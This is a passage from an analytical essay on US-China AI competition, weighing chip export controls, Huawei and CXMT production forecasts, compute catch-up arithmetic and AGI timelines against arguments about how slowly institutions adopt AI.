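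Ding attributes the delay to the need for organisations to change how they work. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing its working environment and checking its results. Ding asks how long it would take to make such adjustments across an entire economy or military.

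Ding was responding to Anthropic, which claims that a government could put new military AI capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". His argument also challenges Heim. Both think wide adoption matters more than a narrow lead in models, but Ding's evidence suggests that institutions limit adoption more than chips do. He points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. If AI follows the same pattern, extra chips could run instances that nobody is ready to use.

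Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison with older technologies. Borrowing a point from Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and that AGI could do the same. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Adding one would also be less risky than hiring a stranger, because the company could copy an instance that had already done the job well. He thinks people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that current models aren't capable enough.

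His own example shows that those models lack a person's ability to learn on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do this, but they might have to train it again for a laboratory that prepared its slides differently. Until AI can learn such things on the job, the number of useful instances depends partly on how many people are available to adapt them.

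Ding's history is therefore a better guide to AI that people must fit into their organisations, while Dwarkesh Patel's argument applies to AI that can do that work itself. Ding briefly acknowledges that self-improving AI might spread faster, and his cases can't rule this out because none of the technologies he studied could reorganise the workplaces that used them. Even AI that could do so would face delays unrelated to its ability. Hospitals would need legal permission to use it, and armed forces would have to buy equipment for it to control.

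Which country adopts AI faster also depends on the kind of AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes rapid growth in Chinese robotaxis, delivery drones and humanoid robots, and argues that China has a sizeable advantage in these physical uses. Many such machines run small models on their own processors and need few data-centre chips, so Heim's claim that a state short of compute can't deploy AI widely applies less to them. Anthropic calls the intelligence of models the most important part of the contest, but also accepts that a country slightly behind could gain an overall advantage by adopting AI faster.

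### Which kinds of work reward numbers

Whether Heim is right depends on how the work divides and on whether the weaker model can do it at all.

| Kind of work | What more instances add | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate jobs that both models do well, such as customer service | Output roughly in proportion, while there is useful work left | Number of instances |
| Searches with an easy check, such as looking for software flaws | More chances to succeed, if the model ever does | Model quality at first, then number |
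| Long plans in which each step depends on the last | Little, and sometimes a loss | Model quality and speed |
| One attack or one dangerous piece of information | Little beyond the first few | Access to a capable model |
| Protecting many different systems | Wider coverage | Quality and number together |
| Jobs that need new routines or equipment | Little until the organisation adapts | Speed of adoption |

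Heim's claim holds best for ordinary economic work once both countries have models that can do it. With seven times the chips, one country could serve seven times as many customers or maintain seven times as much software, and the other could not catch up with a slightly better model. The claim is weakest when a capability is new, because running more copies of a model doesn't help if the model can't do the task.

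A task that only the best model can do can quickly become one where the number of copies matters more. In April 2026 only one model could finish UK AISI's simulated attack, and by July the best models finished it more often than not. At that point a state with many chips could run such attacks, or test its own defences against them, on a much larger scale than a state with few. But the best new models will by then be attempting tasks that no number of older copies can do.

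## How the expected date of AGI changes the answer

A rival with fewer chips can often still reach the same capability, only later, so the value of denying it chips depends partly on when AGI arrives. If AGI is near, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, but the rival may already own the chips it needs. If AGI is far off, the rival has time to build its own chip industry.

### Catching up with a fixed stock of chips

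Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and never gets any more. It can still reach the leader's present level once better methods have cut the compute needed tenfold:

**years to catch up = ln 10 / ln (yearly efficiency gain)**

A tenfold gain in efficiency takes 2.1 years if methods become three times as efficient each year, which is the usual estimate for pretraining. It takes 1.3 years at the rate of sixfold a year estimated for frontier models, and 0.6 years at 60-fold, the high estimate for developers who are catching up.

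If the leader's compute meanwhile grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, it will be about 116 times the follower's in two years. A follower whose compute stays fixed would then need ln 116 / ln *g* years to match the leader, where *g* is the yearly efficiency gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to reach the leader's present level, fixed chips | Lag behind the level the leader reaches in two years, fixed chips | Lag if both sides' chips grow 3.4-fold a year |
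|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 14 months | 5 months |

The follower can therefore reach any fixed threshold, including AGI if known methods lead there, but it falls further behind the frontier every year. If the leader reached AGI in two years and methods improved sixfold a year, the follower would reach it 2.7 years after the leader.

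Chinese models have trailed American ones by about six to eight months. A follower whose compute stayed fixed at a tenth of the leader's could reach the leader's present level that quickly only if the compute needed to reach it fell between 32-fold and 100-fold a year. Distillation may make such rates possible. But Chinese labs' supply of chips has also been growing, and when both sides' compute grows, the ordinary sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed gives a lag of nine months. The short lag is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if chip denial stopped China's supply from growing, which has never happened.

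### Why a chip industry takes years to build

Most AI chips combine a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. China has trouble making enough of both.

The first obstacle to making logic dies in China is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI, in a 2026 forecast of Huawei's output, expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

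Huawei could make its dies larger to fit more transistors, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone chips usable would leave only 12% usable if the dies had about six times the area. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but it won't do this in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips made on a much denser process by 2028.

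HBM is the tighter limit for now. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, has to equip its production lines to stack memory dies and then learn to stack them without ruining too many. Epoch AI forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes it takes another five months to turn a wafer into finished AI chips.

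Stockpiles hid the shortage for a while. The United States announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

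### How much Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar figure using assumptions meant to favour Huawei.

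| Forecast | Assumption | Year | Huawei's compute output relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Two million Huawei chips | 2026 | 4% |
| McGuire | Four million Huawei chips | 2027 | 2% |
| Epoch AI | All sources of memory | 2026 | under 4% |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1% |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply | 2028 | 11% |
| Epoch AI | Very rapid growth of Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

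Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, which is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. The remaining 510,000 would depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

These estimates provide a partial check on a September 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. The forecast was close on Chinese HBM but too low on total production, partly because Huawei designed a chip around slower memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. A shortage of one component can therefore lead a company to redesign its product, with some loss of performance.

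More memory alone won't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in processing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total processing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The 2028 gap in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text, is only 32-fold, so Huawei's chips may be more useful for running models than their processing power suggests.

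Chinese companies could not buy enough chips, and this has been a bigger problem for them than price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's older Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's processing power at a third of the price, so it offered similar value for money.

News from autumn 2026 is mixed. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will release the first version of its Ascend 960 in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than McGuire had expected. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a planned memory design with twice the density of data connections in the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Neither announcement shows that Huawei can manufacture in volume.

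The evidence on production supports the pessimistic forecasts. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) said that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume and that CXMT's newest type of HBM was reportedly still in an early production run. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

Later years are harder to predict. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000. It made $19.6 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, which could help pay for HBM production lines. But the profit came from ordinary memory, so CXMT also has a commercial reason to keep making it.

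If China could get new chips only from Huawei, its disadvantage would gradually move towards these ratios. If effective compute grows 13.6-fold a year, the lag formula given earlier gives a lag of 15 months for a ratio of 25 to one, which is roughly the gap in 2026 with all sources of memory, and 21 months for a ratio of 100 to one. These figures are rough because both countries have other chipmakers, but they fall within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. For the lag to grow this long, the United States would have to shut off almost all smuggled and rented compute, and enough time would have to pass for China's existing chips to become a small part of its total.

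The United States could also relieve China's compute shortage by allowing chip exports. McGuire calculated that getting three million Nvidia H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its domestic chipmakers could produce annually until at least 2028 or 2029.

### If AGI arrives in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project accepts that decisive advances in the 2030s would favour China, partly because of how soon China could make its own chips. It thinks China may make them in significant quantities in the early 2030s if enforcement of chip controls remains weak. Strict enforcement that also covered manufacturing equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s.

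The group gives electricity as its other reason. It expects the United States to find enough power for its chips in 2027 and 2028 but thinks China's energy advantage would matter more in the following decade.

Epoch AI's forecast suggests that China may not catch up with the US even by the early 2030s. In the forecast's optimistic case, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the present ratio between the two countries is also seven to one, so China could stop depending on imported chips without narrowing the gap.

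Yet Huawei would be making more chips every year than the millions Amodei expected AGI to take, and better methods would have reduced the number needed. By 2030 a shortage of chips might still determine who reached AGI first and who could run more instances of it, but it would be much less likely to keep China from reaching AGI at all.

If AGI is further away, there is also more time for shocks to the American chip supply. A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that it ignored a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war could cut off the United States' main source of new AI chips, and a calculation based only on factories leaves out this risk.

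### From "AGI soon" to "compute binds"

People who expect AGI within a few years often conclude that compute will determine who wins. This follows only if AGI will come from scaling known methods, the rival doesn't already have enough chips, and a lead of months will be decisive.

If AGI is near, it is more likely to come from scaling the current approach, because developers have only a few years to discover a new one and are already building data centres for the current one. But AGI could also be near because of a method that needs little compute, such as the one Byrnes expects.

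The same assumption shaped policy. A February 2026 Brookings commentary cites the historian Chris Miller's account that belief in scaling laws drove the American export controls on chips in 2022. The commentary argues for loosening the controls if superintelligence isn't close. That goes too far if chips also limit how widely a country can use less advanced AI, but the commentary is right that a delay of a few years matters most when those years are decisive.

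The assumption about the rival's chips is less likely to hold the sooner AGI arrives, because export controls mainly affect future purchases. If a country's stock normally doubled every nine months, a complete halt to new supplies would leave it with 40% of the chips it would otherwise have had after one year, 16% after two years and 1% after five. If AGI is only a year away, a new restriction has little time to work.

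China's existing chips could also support a very large training run. At the speed DeepSeek reached in training V3, a million H100-equivalents could complete a run 100 times as large as Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's was in about six and a half months. China has more than a million in total, though not in one place. Nobody knows whether such a run would be enough for AGI, and it would leave fewer chips for the research needed to make it succeed. Still, the less compute AGI needs beyond what today's largest runs use, the more likely China is to have enough already.

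Chip denial would therefore have the most effect if AGI arrived after new restrictions had shrunk China's chip stock but before Chinese factories could make up the shortfall. On these forecasts, that period runs from about two years after an effective ban to sometime in the 2030s. It would be shorter if chip smuggling and compute rental continued.

### When a lead of months would be decisive

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explain when a short lead would matter. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced the chip controls, so he has a stake in defending them. But the article also describes futures in which the controls achieve little. It distinguishes eight possible worlds by whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing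 for the frontier. China is racing in four of them.

| If China is racing | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them | Controls buy time, but are nearly useless if China has its own chips |
| AI stays limited and uneven | Controls still slow China, but shouldn't obstruct American sales elsewhere | Controls bring less benefit and could sometimes be counterproductive |

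Current evidence is split between the two columns. Chinese labs have matched American models within months, which suggests that models are easy to copy, but Huawei's output shows that the hardware for running them widely is hard to reproduce. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this combination. They also note that tighter export controls can make copying harder, so which column a country is in depends partly on its rival's policy.

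They think that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence. AI that improves itself could make the lead permanent, but they treat this as an extreme case, not the expected one. In their account, a country that reaches superintelligence first would have to decide whether to stop others from following. A lead of seven months is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something in that time that the follower can't later undo, such as disabling a rival's AI programme or using its better AI to build a lasting military advantage.

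If copying is easy, the same seven months could give the leader little more than a head start on defence. Sullivan and Feldman still think reaching superintelligence first would matter, because even a brief period in which only a rival had it would be dangerous. This gives both countries a reason to race even if neither expects to keep a lead.

### Forecasts that keep moving

Jeffrey Ding thinks people have relied too much on early dates. In his newsletter ChinAI, he says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. He points out that Amodei's January 2025 forecast was for 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's May 2026 paper is about 2028.

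The example is weaker than Ding suggests. Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027. Even if the forecast slipped by about a year, sixteen months passed in the meantime, so the expected date still came closer. Repeated false alarms are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they are weak evidence about how far away AGI is now. The rapid rise in test scores since 2024 is more direct evidence, although it can't establish a date either.

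Ding's argument about national power doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI. If AI takes ten years or more to change economies and armed forces, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, a lead of several months in 2028 would matter less, and the drawbacks of chip controls would matter more. Ding fears that the controls will speed up China's efforts to make advanced chips and encourage companies to build supply chains that future controls can't reach.

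Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls, and that there is little evidence its industry will challenge American leadership. Both could be right, because controls can give China more reason to build its own industry while denying it the tools to do so. Epoch AI's forecast implies that the lack of tools will matter more until at least 2030. Ding is concerned about the period after that, for which nobody has a reliable forecast of Chinese production.

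A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding gives too little attention to AI that improves itself. Such AI could speed up adoption and also shorten the time China needs to catch up in chipmaking. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research. If Chinese models stay only months behind, Chinese engineers could use them to solve problems in lithography and memory, though they would still have to build the factories.
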